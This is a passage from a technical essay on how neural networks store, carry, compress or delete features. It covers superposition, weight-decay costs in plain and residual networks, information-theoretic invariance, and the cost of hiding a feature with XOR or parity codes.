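The numerator depends on how strongly the layer stores the feature, and the denominator adds the interference from every other feature. If the network ignores boats, cats have capacity 1²/(1² + 0²) = 1 and boats have capacity 0 by convention. If it stores the two in opposite directions, each has capacity 1²/(1² + (−1)²) = ½. The total is 1 in both cases, and in general it cannot exceed the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues used an equivalent measure and found that equally important features tend to have particular fractional capacities. For example, three features at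 the corners of a triangle in two dimensions have ⅔ each, and five in a pentagon have ⅖.

Suppose a little more capacity for cats would lower the loss by 5 units, while taking the same amount from boats would raise it by 3. The network can then lower the loss by 2 units by moving that capacity from boats to cats. When capacity is divided optimally, no such move helps, so every feature that has a fraction of a dimension yields the same marginal benefit, λ. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal benefit is still above λ at capacity 1, and none if it is below λ at capacity 0.

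A useless feature has a marginal benefit of zero at every capacity, so the rule excludes it whenever λ is positive. If there is room for every useful feature, extra capacity has no value, so λ is zero and the rule gives no reason to exclude anything, as in the example with a spare dimension.

Whether useful features share dimensions depends on how the marginal benefit changes. If it falls as a feature gains capacity, splitting a dimension can pay. If it rises, the best solution gives each feature all or nothing. To see which happens when, Scherlis and colleagues analysed a network that predicts a weighted sum of squared features, Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², with fewer units than features. They scaled every feature to variance 1 and measured sparsity by the average fourth power of its strength, k, which is larger for sparser features. For k above 3, the optimal network

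- ignores feature i if vᵢ is below 2λ/(k − 1),
- gives it a dimension of its own if vᵢ is above λ,
- and gives it a fraction of a dimension in between.

If features are uniformly distributed around zero when active, k = 1.8/p. At p = 0.01, k is 180, so features share dimensions if their importance is between about 1% of λ and λ. Once p reaches 0.6, k is at most 3 and sharing never helps. This limit is close to the 4/7 from the cat-and-boat calculation, although the two networks perform different tasks.

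With six features in three dimensions, Scherlis and colleagues found that the network of Elhage and colleagues kept a feature in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the rest. The network Scherlis and colleagues designed gave such a feature a full dimension. Both networks ignored features that were unimportant enough, and this shared result is the one relevant to whether networks drop unhelpful features.

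A network can also combine correlated features into one. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on pairs of features, a and b, that were always active together but with unrelated strengths. When the network was too narrow to represent every feature and the features were not very sparse, it stored the combination (a + b)/√2 and discarded the difference, (a − b)/√2. The network did not keep a and b separate, but a probe can still partly predict each from their sum.

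### Why overlap is not a hidden code

A feature in superposition still has a direction, and a weighted sum along that direction can read the feature with some interference. In the cat-and-boat network with W = [1, −1], a linear probe can predict a boat whenever the activation is negative. It is wrong only when the image contains both objects and the cat is stronger. At p = 0.1, this happens in 0.5% of images, while a probe that never predicted a boat would be wrong in 10%.

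If p is at most ½, a non-linear probe cannot improve on this threshold. A positive activation is more likely to come from a cat alone than from a cat with a weaker boat, so "no boat" is the best guess. The network has lost the information needed to detect the boats that the probe misses. The hidden tile code (s, s·c), by contrast, loses no information about colour.

The distinction is less clear in layers with many dimensions. Non-linear algorithms from compressed sensing, a field that reconstructs long lists of numbers from few measurements, can remove interference when only a few features are active at once. A non-linear probe may therefore outperform a linear one on features that are only in superposition. A moderate gap between the two probes is not enough to show that a network has re-encoded a feature in a complex non-linear form.

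Limited width could also, in principle, favour a truly non-linear code. Elhage and colleagues give an example that packs two numbers between 0 and 1 into one:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z,

where ⌊Zx⌋ means Zx rounded down to a whole number. With Z = 3, x = 0.5 and y = 0.2, t is (1 + 0.2)/3 = 0.4. To decode it, multiply by 3 to get 1.2. The whole part, 1, places x between ⅓ and ⅔, and the remainder, 0.2, is y. A network cannot compute sudden jumps, but it can approximate them with steep slopes. Even with fairly gentle slopes, this code reproduced two always-active features with less error than keeping one of them or storing their average. Overlap helps least with such features, so a non-linear code has the most to offer there. Elhage and colleagues nevertheless doubt that networks use such codes widely, since most of a network's computation is linear.

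Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, calculated the density of the best possible code. If the strength of an active feature takes many bits to encode, the code needs at least about p dimensions per feature, where p is the probability that a feature is active. At p = 0.1, that allows about ten features per dimension. The toy networks roughly followed this limit as sparsity changed, but they stayed at one or two features per dimension over ranges where a denser code was possible. Marshall and Kirchner describe these arrangements as robust but suboptimal. They also show that, for some tasks, the optimal code can almost never be decoded in a practical amount of time.

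Noise also favours less dense codes. Suppose each of ten layers randomly switches off 10% of its units, as in dropout training. Marshall and Kirchner estimate that a code with no redundancy keeps about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the layer's capacity, while an error-correcting code can keep about 90%. Limited width therefore favours packing features tightly, but the need to read them reliably limits how complicated the packing can become.

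### Overlap in real language models

A language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens (words and word fragments) in at most a few thousand dimensions. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined whether such models ignore the rarer features or represent all features with overlap. They used a version of the toy model with up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others. When the network represented only the most common features, its loss was close to 4/3 times the summed frequencies of the ignored ones. In that case, the benefit of extra width depended on how quickly frequencies fell from common features to rare ones. When the network represented nearly all the features with overlap, the loss was roughly inversely proportional to width for a wide range of frequency distributions.

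The second result follows from geometry. If many more than m directions share m dimensions, their squared overlaps are typically around 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference. Liu and colleagues then found strong superposition in four families of openly available language models, whose losses fell with width about as the toy model predicts. The loss curves alone are indirect evidence, because several other theories also predict that loss falls as a power of model size. Every feature in the toy model helped to lower the loss, so the comparison supports overlap among useful features but does not test what happens to useless ones.

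Liu and colleagues also found that, with the data unchanged, strong weight decay led the toy network to ignore most features, while weak decay led it to represent nearly all of them. A reversed version of weight decay, which pushed each Wᵢ towards length 1, had the same effect as weak decay. Among networks of the same width, those with more superposition had lower loss. Strong weight decay had therefore removed features that would have lowered the loss, much as Hinton and van Camp's penalty did when they applied it at full strength from the start.

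Evidence from individual units is harder to interpret. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared the 30% of units in the language model GPT-2 that responded most strongly to positive film reviews in the IMDB dataset with the 30% that responded most strongly to negative ones. The two groups overlapped by more than 60%, against the 30% expected by chance. Shared units do not establish that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, because positive and negative reviews share much of their language, and a unit can also respond to two features whose directions are at right angles if neither direction lines up with the unit.

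Overlap also makes it harder to find connections between features. If two features' directions overlap, the weights can appear to link them even though the task doesn't require a link. Olah, Turner and Conerly (*A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, 2025) regard this as a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour as a whole rather than on single examples. If a useless feature has a small effect on the output, that effect may therefore be interference rather than a sign that the network uses the feature.

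### Parameters for computing in superposition

A network can store many features in few dimensions because, by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This only helps if few features are active at once. If each feature is active with a fixed probability, adding features increases the interference between those active at the same time. Under this assumption, Elhage and colleagues derive a limit on the number of features that grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

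Computing new features takes much more. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) consider a network that receives m yes-or-no features, only a few of which are true at once, and must compute m′ new features, each of which is true when a particular pair of inputs is true. Their lower bound starts from a counting argument. If one network design must handle every such task, each task needs its own parameter settings. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 possible pairs, so choosing a pair for each of 1,000 outputs takes about 18,900 bits, or 19 per output. In general, the parameters need on the order of m′ log m′ bits, even if the network may make some mistakes.

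A layer with n units has about n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, a network needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) units to compute m′ features, so n units can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to this limit, with on the order of √m′ log m′ units and m′ log² m′ parameters. Quadrupling the number of computed features therefore takes roughly twice as many units but at least four times as many parameters. Adler and colleagues later found one of the construction's techniques in small networks trained by gradient descent.

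Superposition thus saves units, but the bound still supports the premise that features take parameters, at least when a network must compute them in a specified way. The same bound covers a network that only has to rearrange its features into a given order. There are 1,000! possible orders for 1,000 features, so specifying one takes about 8,500 bits. If any arrangement will do, however, nothing has to be specified. This is true of a useless feature that random weights happen to pass on, so the bound gives no reason to think that such a feature requires more parameters.

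### What the toy model leaves out

Elhage and colleagues gave their networks unlimited data. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained two-dimensional versions of these networks on data sets of different sizes, using 10,000 equally important features, each active with probability 0.001. On small data sets, the networks stored individual training examples, arranged as the corners of a polygon. On large ones, they stored five features in a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. All the features were equally useful, so a network can ignore helpful features. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Jermyn reported that the networks switched from storing examples to storing features when each feature had appeared about ten times. When he repeated one example five times in a data set of 30,000, the network stored that example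 in place of one of the five features.

The phase diagram also describes the best solution, which training may not reach. McGrath found combinations of importance and sparsity where the loss has two separate minima, and training can reach the better one from far fewer starting points than the other. For some of their small networks, Elhage and colleagues had to train 1,000 copies and keep the one with the lowest loss. According to work by Lecomte and colleagues, cited in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, starting weights can make units respond to several features even when the network is wide enough to keep those features apart. Limited width may therefore not be the reason that features overlap.

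The main toy model also has only one compressed layer, and its loss directly rewards recovering each feature. In a deep network, a feature's importance depends on what later layers do with it, and a weight penalty can affect it at every layer it passes through. A feature that is useless by itself may be essential in combination with another. If a tile's label depends only on whether s·c is 1 or −1, neither shape nor colour predicts the label alone, but an early layer must keep both until a later layer multiplies them.

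The model also doesn't allow for features that become useful later. In a language model, a detail of one word may not help predict the next word but may determine a word fifty places later. Training can reward keeping that detail because the later prediction is part of the same loss, but it cannot reward keeping a feature that will matter only after the task changes. If boats are useless now and essential in the next task, their current importance is still zero, so a crowded layer will drop them.

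## What it costs to carry a feature through the layers, and what it costs to delete it

In the toy model, the pressure to drop a useless feature disappears once a layer has more dimensions than it needs. A penalty on squared weights can create another pressure to drop it. In some deep networks, every layer needs weights to pass a feature on, so a useless feature adds to the penalty at each layer. In others, features pass through without any weights, and removing one requires weights. The penalty should therefore favor dropping useless features in the first design and keeping them in the second.

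### Carrying a feature through a plain network

In a plain network, each layer receives the input only through weighted sums of the previous layer's activations. Suppose a feature has to pass through L layers unchanged, and each layer multiplies it by a single weight. The product of the L weights must be 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest when every weight is 1, which gives a sum of L. A ReLU doesn't change this minimum as long as the activation is never negative, which a bias in the first layer can ensure. Setting all L weights to zero drops the feature and reduces the sum to zero.

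Carrying a weak copy of a feature incurs almost the same weight penalty (the sum of squared weights) as carrying a full one. If the feature only has to arrive at strength r, the penalty is smallest when every weight is r^(1/L), which gives a total of L·r^(2/L) over L layers. In a network with 50 layers, weakening a feature a hundredfold lowers the penalty from 50 to about 42, while dropping it lowers the penalty to zero. Hiding a feature in a non-linear form doesn't lower the penalty either. Carrying the tile activations as (s, s·c) through 50 layers incurs a penalty of 100, the same as carrying (s, c), because both take two directions, while carrying shape alone incurs a penalty of 50.

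The same count applies to useful features. If training minimises the loss plus 10⁻⁴ times the sum of the squared weights, then carrying a feature through 50 layers adds 0.005 to that total. The network with the lowest total drops any feature that lowers the loss by less than 0.005. Under the two-part code, the reduction in code length per example needed to justify a feature fell as the data set grew. With the weight penalty, the threshold stays the same as the data set grows, unless the trainers change the penalty.

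### From one feature to a whole function

Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, extended this count to everything a network computes. Let R(f) be the smallest sum of squared weights and biases with which a network of L layers can compute the function f. As L grows, R(f)/L tends to a limit that lies between two measures of rank:

Jacobian rank of f ≤ limit of R(f)/L ≤ bottleneck rank of f.

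The Jacobian rank is the largest number of independent directions in which the output can move when the input changes slightly. The bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which one can compress the input into k numbers and still compute the output from them. For a network that flags circles, k is 1. The two ranks agree for many functions, and Jacot conjectures that the limit always equals the bottleneck rank.

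The upper bound comes from a network built in three parts. The first few layers compute the k numbers, the last few compute the output, and the layers in between copy the k numbers, each adding k to the sum of squared weights. Extra depth only adds copying layers, so in a very deep network they account for nearly all of that sum. To test this, Jacot trained a 13-layer network on 500 examples of a function that maps 50 inputs to 50 outputs through only four intermediate numbers. The activations in the middle layers ended up with about four dimensions. The squared weights summed to about 78, and copying four numbers through 13 layers would account for 52 of that.

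Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, worked out the terms that the limit leaves out:

R(f) ≈ L·R⁽⁰⁾(f) + R⁽¹⁾(f) + R⁽²⁾(f)/L.

R⁽⁰⁾ is the rank that appears in the limit, and R⁽¹⁾ measures how irregular f is. Where f has full rank, R⁽¹⁾ is at least twice the logarithm of the product of the factors by which f stretches small changes in its input. In a linear network with stretching factors sᵢ, the exact cost is L·Σ sᵢ^(2/L), the formula for a weak copy summed over directions.

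When Jacot trained networks on a task of rank 2, greater depth led to lower rank. Within each range of depths that gave the same rank, the sum of squared weights grew linearly with depth, with a slope equal to that rank. Beyond 25 layers, training failed and all the weights went to zero.

Another of Jacot's experiments shows a network removing a particular feature. The task was to predict the loss of an optimisation process over the steps following a given starting point. This loss depended almost entirely on the point's position along a fixed axis and its distance from that axis, so the angle around the axis barely mattered. In the second hidden layer of a 25-layer network, points that differed only in this angle had collapsed together.

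The theory covers fully connected networks with ReLUs or similar functions, sufficiently wide layers, and weights whose sum of squares is at or near its minimum. For N training examples, N(N + 1) units per layer always suffice, though far fewer often do. The proof that nearly all layers have low-dimensional activations also requires that the output not be too sensitive to small changes in the weights, which training with a large learning rate encourages. An explicit penalty on the weights may not be necessary, since training on the cross-entropy loss alone is known to have a similar bias. But training does not always find the minimum. Jacot often obtained networks with more dimensions than the task required, and a useless feature could survive in the extra dimensions.

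### Few directions can still hold many features

A low rank limits the number of directions, but a single direction can still carry several features. Suppose the tile network stores the single activation s + 0.5c. Red circles are then at 1.5, blue circles at 0.5, red squares at −0.5 and blue squares at −1.5. The sign gives the shape, but the colours alternate along the line, so a non-linear probe can separate them and a single threshold can't. Carrying this activation through 50 layers adds 50 to the weight penalty, the same as carrying shape alone. Dropping colour would save only the 0.25 that its weight of 0.5 adds in the first layer.

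For useful features, the rank term by itself favours a complex code. A rank-1 function can fit any finite training set by sending each example to its own point on a line and then mapping those points to the required outputs. Jacot showed that, at a large enough depth, the network that fits the training set with the smallest penalty is approximately rank 1. Packing several useful features into one dimension would then incur a smaller penalty than carrying them separately.

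The irregularity term works against packing a task into fewer dimensions. For a task of rank k, the R⁽¹⁾ of a rank-1 solution grows like 2(1 − 1/k) ln N, because the line has to pass close to more outputs as the number of examples N increases. When k is 2, this is ln N, or about 14 for a million examples, while packing two dimensions into one saves about L, the number of layers. In a 50-layer network, this term alone would outweigh the saving only with roughly e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) examples.

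Jacot never saw training reach a solution that packed several dimensions into fewer and still fitted the data. One likely reason is that such solutions are so narrow that a small change in the weights ruins them, so gradient descent with a reasonable learning rate cannot settle there. This argument covers only packing into a single dimension, and Jacot leaves open why training also avoids packing, say, five dimensions into three.

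### Residual networks reverse the count

Most large networks today, including language models, are residual. A residual layer adds its result to the activations it receives:

a_next = a + F(a).

If all the weights in F are zero, the activations pass through unchanged, so the network needs no nonzero weights in F to carry a feature to any depth, whether or not the feature is useful.

Deleting one takes weights. Let v be a vector of length 1 in the feature's direction, so that the feature's strength is v·a. To remove it, some layer has to add −(v·a)v. If F is a single weight matrix, that matrix is −vvᵀ, and its squared entries sum to 1. If F contains ReLUs, as it usually does, one unit can handle only one sign of v·a, so deletion takes two:

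−v·ReLU(v·a) + v·ReLU(−v·a) = −(v·a)v.

Each of the two units has an incoming and an outgoing weight vector, each with squared length 1, so the squared lengths sum to 4. Scaling the incoming weights up and the outgoing weights down to compensate only increases the sum. If the feature's strength is never negative, one unit is enough and the sum is 2.

| Design | Squared weights to keep one direction | Squared weights to delete it |
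|---|---|---|
| Plain network with L layers | L | 0 |
| Residual network, F a single matrix | 0 | 1 |
| Residual network, F with ReLUs | 0 | 4 |

In a residual network, a parameter penalty favours leaving a useless feature unchanged. Re-encoding the feature would incur a larger penalty than deleting it, since the network would have to delete the old code and also write a new one.

The count assumes that the feature is already among the activations. If a layer would have to compute the feature first, the network can set the weights that compute it to zero, which leaves fewer nonzero weights and nothing to delete. The same is true of weights that copy a feature from the input into the first layer, provided that no useful feature depends on them. Because carrying a feature requires nothing extra, a useless one can persist, but mainly when it enters together with useful features or when one layer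 computes it for use there and later layers don't need it.

"Leaky" residual networks fall between the two designs because each layer passes on only part of its input. If each layer keeps 90%, a feature that no layer renews falls to about 0.5% of its strength after 50 layers, and renewing it requires nonzero weights. *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning* (Jacot and Kaiser, 2024) defines the "cost of identity" as the smallest sum of squared weights that can reproduce a layer's activations. If the activations are never negative and biases are left out, this cost equals the number of dimensions the activations span. In leaky networks trained on a task that passes through five dimensions, the activations in the middle layers again shrank to five dimensions.

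Jacot and Kaiser note that this narrowing is harder to observe in ordinary residual networks, though it can occur if the outputs become very large. Without biases, a leaky residual network is mathematically equivalent to an ordinary one whose outputs are e⁵ (about 148) times larger. In the ordinary network, the useful features have grown, so a feature that merely passes through is small by comparison. Cross-entropy training makes outputs grow, but slowly.

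### Normalisation and limited room

Residual networks usually include layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a fixed overall size before the next computation. A useless feature takes up part of that size, so the useful features shrink. Suppose the activations contain one useful and one useless feature of equal strength. After normalisation, the useful feature is smaller by a factor of √2 than it would be alone, so a later unit needs a weight √2 times as large to read it equally well. That raises the unit's squared weight from 1 to 2. Deleting the useless feature adds 4 to the total squared weight, so deletion lowers the total overall once more than four such units read the useful feature.

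In a layer with 1,000 equally strong features, a useless one accounts for only a thousandth of the activation vector's squared length. Deleting it is then worthwhile only if the squares of the weights that take the other features as input sum to about 4,000, which is possible in a large network. The network can instead enlarge the useful features until the useless one hardly matters.

A theorem by Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, suggests that networks eventually delete unhelpful features, at least near the output. It covers deep residual networks and transformers (the usual design for language models) with layer normalisation and a penalty on the weights. In the best possible network, all training examples of a class have nearly the same activations in the last layer before the output, and the differences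 shrink as the network gets deeper. Whatever varies within a class, such as the colour of circles, has almost vanished from that layer. Their experiments on images and language also showed more of this collapse in deeper networks. The result is compatible with earlier layers carrying a useless feature intact, at no penalty, until a late layer removes it. The theorem describes the global optimum, which training may not reach.

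Limited room is the other reason to delete a feature. With a penalty of 10⁻⁴ per unit of squared weight, a deletion that takes 4 units adds 0.0004 to the loss, so it is worthwhile if the useless feature's interference adds more than that. In the network that stored cats and boats in one dimension, useless boats at full strength added p²/6, where p is the probability that each object appears. This is about 0.0017 at p = 0.1 and about 0.000017 at p = 0.01. If a residual layer had to remove interference of this size, deletion would lower the total loss for the more common feature but raise it for the rarer one.

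### What weight decay does to an unused feature

The arguments so far compare finished networks. Weight decay also acts step by step. With learning rate η and penalty strength λ, plain gradient descent changes each weight by

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η·(slope of the loss with respect to w).

If later layers ignore a feature, the weights that carry only that feature have no effect on the loss, so only weight decay changes them. After t steps at learning rate η and decay coefficient λ, each weight is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times its starting value. At ηλ = 10⁻⁴, it halves about every 6,900 steps. In the tile network with colour disconnected, the activations go from (s, c) to (s, 0.5c) after 6,900 steps and to about (s, 0.001c) after 69,000. If ten successive layers of a plain network carry the feature with one weight each, all ten weights shrink together and the signal halves about every 690 steps. People usually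 lower η towards the end of training, which slows the decay.

*Feature Learning in L2-regularized DNNs*, by Jacot, Golikov and colleagues, describes where this process ends in a fully connected network. At a minimum of the penalised loss, each weight matrix acts only on directions present in the previous layer's activations, and each layer keeps only the information about the input needed to produce the next layer's activations.

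Weight decay alone never shrinks a feature to exactly zero in a finite number of steps. Without noise, a linear probe can still read the shrunken feature by scaling it back up, with a weight of 1,000 for the activations (s, 0.001c). A probe with limited weights or too little training may miss the feature, which would make it look as if the network had removed it. Only noise or rounding destroys the information. Many networks store activations in the 16-bit format bfloat16, whose values are about 0.008 apart just above 1 and about 0.004 apart just below it. Suppose one unit holds s + 0.001c, where s = 1 and colour c is either 1 or −1. The two possible values, 1.001 and 0.999, both round to 1, so colour is lost. If a separate unit holds 0.001c, colour survives because bfloat16 stores small numbers with about the same relative precision as larger ones.

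In a residual network, weight decay cannot shrink a feature that passes along the direct path, because that path has no weights. Weight decay can also restore a deleted feature. Suppose a layer deletes v with two ReLU units, and later layers have stopped responding to v. The deleting weights then have no effect on the loss, so they decay. When the incoming and outgoing weights have all halved, the layer subtracts only a quarter of the feature, leaving three quarters of it in the activations.

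### Limiting the information in the weights

Counting directions and squared weights leaves some room for weak traces and packed codes. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, count information instead, which treats every code for a feature alike. Let x be the input, y the label and z a layer's activations. Their definitions are:

- A *nuisance* n is anything that affects the input but is statistically independent of the label, so I(y; n) = 0.
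- Activations are *sufficient* if they keep all the information the input has about the label, so I(z; y) = I(x; y).
- Sufficient activations are *minimal* if no other sufficient activations contain less information about the input, I(z; x).
- Activations are *invariant* to n if I(z; n) = 0, which is the strict sense of "dropped".

For sufficient activations, Achille and Soatto prove that

I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y).

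Since z depends on the label and the nuisance only through x, it cannot contain more information about the two together than it contains about x, which is I(z; x). Because z is sufficient, it contains at least I(x; y) about the label. The label and the nuisance are independent, so the same information cannot count towards both, and z can contain at most I(z; x) − I(x; y) about the nuisance.

In the tile example, the input has two bits and the label "circle" uses one. The bound allows one bit about colour if z = (s, c) and none if z = (s, 0). The hidden code (s, s·c) also contains two bits about the input, so it is no closer to minimal than (s, c). A network that minimised I(z; x) would therefore have to drop colour rather than hide it.

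A useless feature is not always a nuisance under this definition, because it can be correlated with the label and still add no information beyond the other features. Early layers may also need a nuisance, such as colour when the label is s·c. In that case, the theory requires only that the final activations contain s·c and nothing else.

### From the weights to the activations

Ordinary training doesn't minimise I(z; x) directly. Achille and Soatto argue that it does so indirectly, by limiting how much information the weights hold about the training data. Noise is what connects the two. They multiply each weight by a random factor with mean 1, where a parameter α sets the amount of noise. The noisier the weights, the less they can record about the data, and the less precisely they can pass on the input. For a single layer, and under technical assumptions such as uncorrelated inputs, they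 prove that the information in the activations per unit, plus a term for the dependence between units, lies between g(α) and g(α) + c, where

g(α) = −½ ln(1 − e^(−α))

and c becomes small when the layer has many inputs. At α = 0.01, g is about 3.3 bits per unit, and at α = 1 it is about 0.33 bits. Adding noise therefore forces information out of the activations, and if the network still performs its task, what it loses must be about nuisances.

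Achille and Soatto tested this on handwritten digits, using ten small squares placed at random over each image as the nuisance. They trained classifiers on the usual loss plus β times the information in the weights, and varied β. To estimate I(z; n), the information the activations carry about the squares, they trained a second network to tell whether a set of activations went with a given pattern of squares. As the information in the weights fell, so did this estimate, while the information about the digit stayed constant. The second network was non-linear, so it could have detected at least some codes that a linear probe would miss. The experiment is therefore better evidence of removal than a linear probe's failure would be, though Achille and Soatto note that the estimate isn't guaranteed to be accurate.

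The mathematical guarantee is much weaker for deep networks. With several layers, the bound on I(z; x) is the smallest value of

(number of units in the layer) × (g(α) + 1)

among the layers, in natural units of about 1.44 bits. Since g is positive, a narrowest layer of 64 units gives a bound above 92 bits however much noise there is. A bound of that size cannot exclude a one-bit feature such as colour. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that the multi-layer bound may be loose, because limiting the weights' information narrows the channel without determining how much of the input passes through it. In residual networks, the argument also has to run from block to block, since the direct paths let information bypass the layers inside each block.

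Another difficulty is that Achille and Soatto's formula for the information in the weights contains an arbitrary constant, so one can use it to compare two noise levels but not to get an absolute number of bits. Ordinary training also leaves out the extra term. To connect their theory to ordinary training, they cite work showing that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from small random batches of data, has a similar bias under certain conditions. They also prove that flat minima, where the loss barely changes when the weights do, have low information. However, one can rescale a ReLU network's weights from layer to layer so that a flat minimum becomes sharp while every output stays the same. Achille and Soatto answer that they proved only that flat minima have low information, not that sharp minima have high information. They concede that making the measure independent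 of such rescaling requires the constant they had set aside.

Whether a feature is really gone depends mostly on the noise. A trained network normally runs with fixed weights and no noise, so its activations may still contain traces of the feature that noise would have hidden. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement* treats activations as random and offers a way to add noise to fixed weights according to how flat the minimum is. A follow-up, *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (2019), defines the information in the weights by how much one can disturb them before performance suffers, and relates it to the "effective information" in the activations. A probe on the undisturbed network may still find more than this effective information.

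## What a complex code costs to write and to read

A plain network can carry the hidden tile code (s, s·c) with the same squared weights as (s, c), so any extra squared weight the hidden code requires must come from writing or reading it. The amount depends on how complicated the code is. Topology, the branch of mathematics that studies which properties of a shape survive stretching and bending, provides one exact measure of that complexity.

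### Shapes that stretching can and cannot untangle

We can treat the activations for all red tiles as one shape and those for all blue tiles as another. A shape's Betti numbers count its separate pieces (β₀), the holes that go right through it (β₁) and its enclosed hollows (β₂). *Topology of Deep Neural Networks* (Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, 2020) uses the sum of the Betti numbers as a measure of topological complexity. The sum is 1 for a disc, which is one piece with no holes, and 2 for a ring, which is one piece with one hole.

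A homeomorphism is a continuous map with a continuous inverse. It can stretch and bend a shape but not tear it, fold it or glue parts of it together, so it leaves the shape's Betti numbers unchanged.

Suppose the red tiles fill a disc of radius 1 and the blue tiles fill a ring around it, between radii 2 and 3. No line separates the colours, because a line with the whole ring on one side has the disc on that side too. No homeomorphism of the plane can help, because the ring will still surround the disc. Adding a dimension helps if the layer computes x² + y² as a third coordinate, which is at most 1 for red tiles and at least 4 for blue ones. Folding the plane also works. Naitzat and colleagues separate two concentric circles with the map (|x|, |y|), which folds all four quarters of the plane onto one. After this fold, |x| + |y| is at most about 1.41 in the disc and at least 2 in the ring,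 so a straight line separates the colours.

Now suppose the red tiles cluster around two diagonal corners of a square, (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the blue tiles around the other two, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each colour has β₀ = 2, and again no line separates them. This time a homeomorphism is enough. Let t = (x + y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1), and send each point (x, y) to

(x + y, x − y + 2t).

The red corners move to (0, 0) and (2, 0) and the blue ones to (1, 3) and (1, 1), so a horizontal line at height ½ separates the colours. The map is invertible because t depends only on x + y, which is still the first coordinate.

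Topological complexity therefore doesn't determine whether a linear probe can identify a class. A linear probe cannot separate the diagonal corners, even though there is no topological obstacle to untangling them. It can identify a class in nine pieces if a line separates all nine from the rest of the data.

### The exclusive-or code

The diagonal corners are what a layer produces when it combines one bit with another by exclusive-or (XOR), an operation whose result is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Let b be the feature and r an unrelated bit, with both values of each equally common. Instead of b, the layer stores c = b XOR r, and it stores r beside it. (In this example c is a code bit, not colour.)

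| b | r | c | c + r | ReLU(c + r − 1) | c + r − 2·ReLU(c + r − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This is the hidden tile code again, with 0 and 1 in place of 1 and −1, so a linear probe fitted by minimising its loss gives even odds. The last column recovers b exactly:

b = c + r − 2·ReLU(c + r − 1).

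Reading b therefore takes one ReLU unit in addition to a weighted sum. Writing the code takes another ReLU unit, because exchanging b and c in the same formula gives the formula for c. A linear code can be written and read without these ReLU units.

One can also count squared weights, as for deletion in a residual network. To turn b into c in place, a layer has to add 1 when b = 0 and r = 1, and subtract 1 when both are 1. A single ReLU unit can only push in one direction, so this takes at least two:

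c = b + ReLU(r − b) − ReLU(b + r − 1).

With the incoming and outgoing weights balanced and the bias included, the squares sum to about 6.3. Restoring b later takes the same again.

| What a residual network does with a 0-or-1 feature | Extra ReLU units | Squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it in a linear code | 0 | 0 |
| Deletes it | 1 | 2 |
| Hides it with XOR | 2 | about 6.3 |
| Hides it and later restores it | 4 | about 12.6 |

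Telling a disc from a ring around it takes more units. The outputs of three ReLU units that respond to directions 120° apart add up to between 0.87 and 1 times the distance from the centre. The sum is therefore at most 1 in the disc and at least 1.73 in the ring, so a threshold between those values separates them. No threshold works for a weighted sum of two units, because there is always a path from the centre to the ring along which the sum never rises, and another along which it never falls.

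### Mixing in more bits

A network could mix b with k − 1 other bits instead of one. Then b is the parity of the k stored bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. Any k − 1 of the bits reveal nothing about b. If S is the sum of all k, then

b = S − 2·ReLU(S − 1) + 2·ReLU(S − 2) − 2·ReLU(S − 3) + …,

with k − 1 ReLU units, because the output has to change direction at every whole number between 0 and k.

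Extra layers reduce the number of units needed. With eight bits, S − 2·ReLU(S − 4) turns 5, 6, 7 and 8 into 3, 2, 1 and 0. This folds the range 0 to 8 onto 0 to 4 without changing whether a number is odd or even. Two more folds of this kind leave b itself, so three units in successive layers can replace seven in one layer.

Parity therefore takes few units, but it is sensitive to errors in the stored bits. If each bit is independently wrong 5% of the time, a linear code gives the right value of b 95% of the time, the XOR of two bits 90.5%, and the parity of eight bits 71.5%.

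The code is also hard to learn. Suppose a later layer has to read b from 64 random bits, and nothing indicates which eight matter. There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose eight bits from 64. The parities of two different sets agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a reader that uses seven of the right bits and one wrong one does no better than chance, and its loss is no lower than if all eight were wrong.

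The gradient is almost as uninformative. With a squared-error loss, only one part of a weight's gradient depends on the correct answers. That part is proportional to the average product of the correct answer (1 or −1) and the output's sensitivity to the weight. Different parities are uncorrelated, so the squares of these averages over all N candidate sets add up to at most the mean squared sensitivity. For a typical candidate set, the average is therefore at most about 1/√N of the typical sensitivity. With 64 bits, that limit is 1/8 for a feature stored in a single bit, 1/45 for an XOR of two bits and about 1/66,500 for a parity of eight.

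### Why hiding a useless feature gains nothing

By these counts, re-encoding b from a linear code into a complex one takes extra weights in the layer that writes the new code, and also in the layer that reads it if later layers use b. If b is useful, the linear code would have lowered the loss just as much without those extra weights. If b is useless, no layer has to read it, but writing the complex code still takes more weights than leaving b alone or deleting it, with no benefit.

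Gradient descent is also unlikely to start building a complex code. If an earlier layer scrambles a useful feature before a later layer can unscramble it, the loss rises. Learning to unscramble the feature first doesn't help either, because there is no scrambled code yet to decode.

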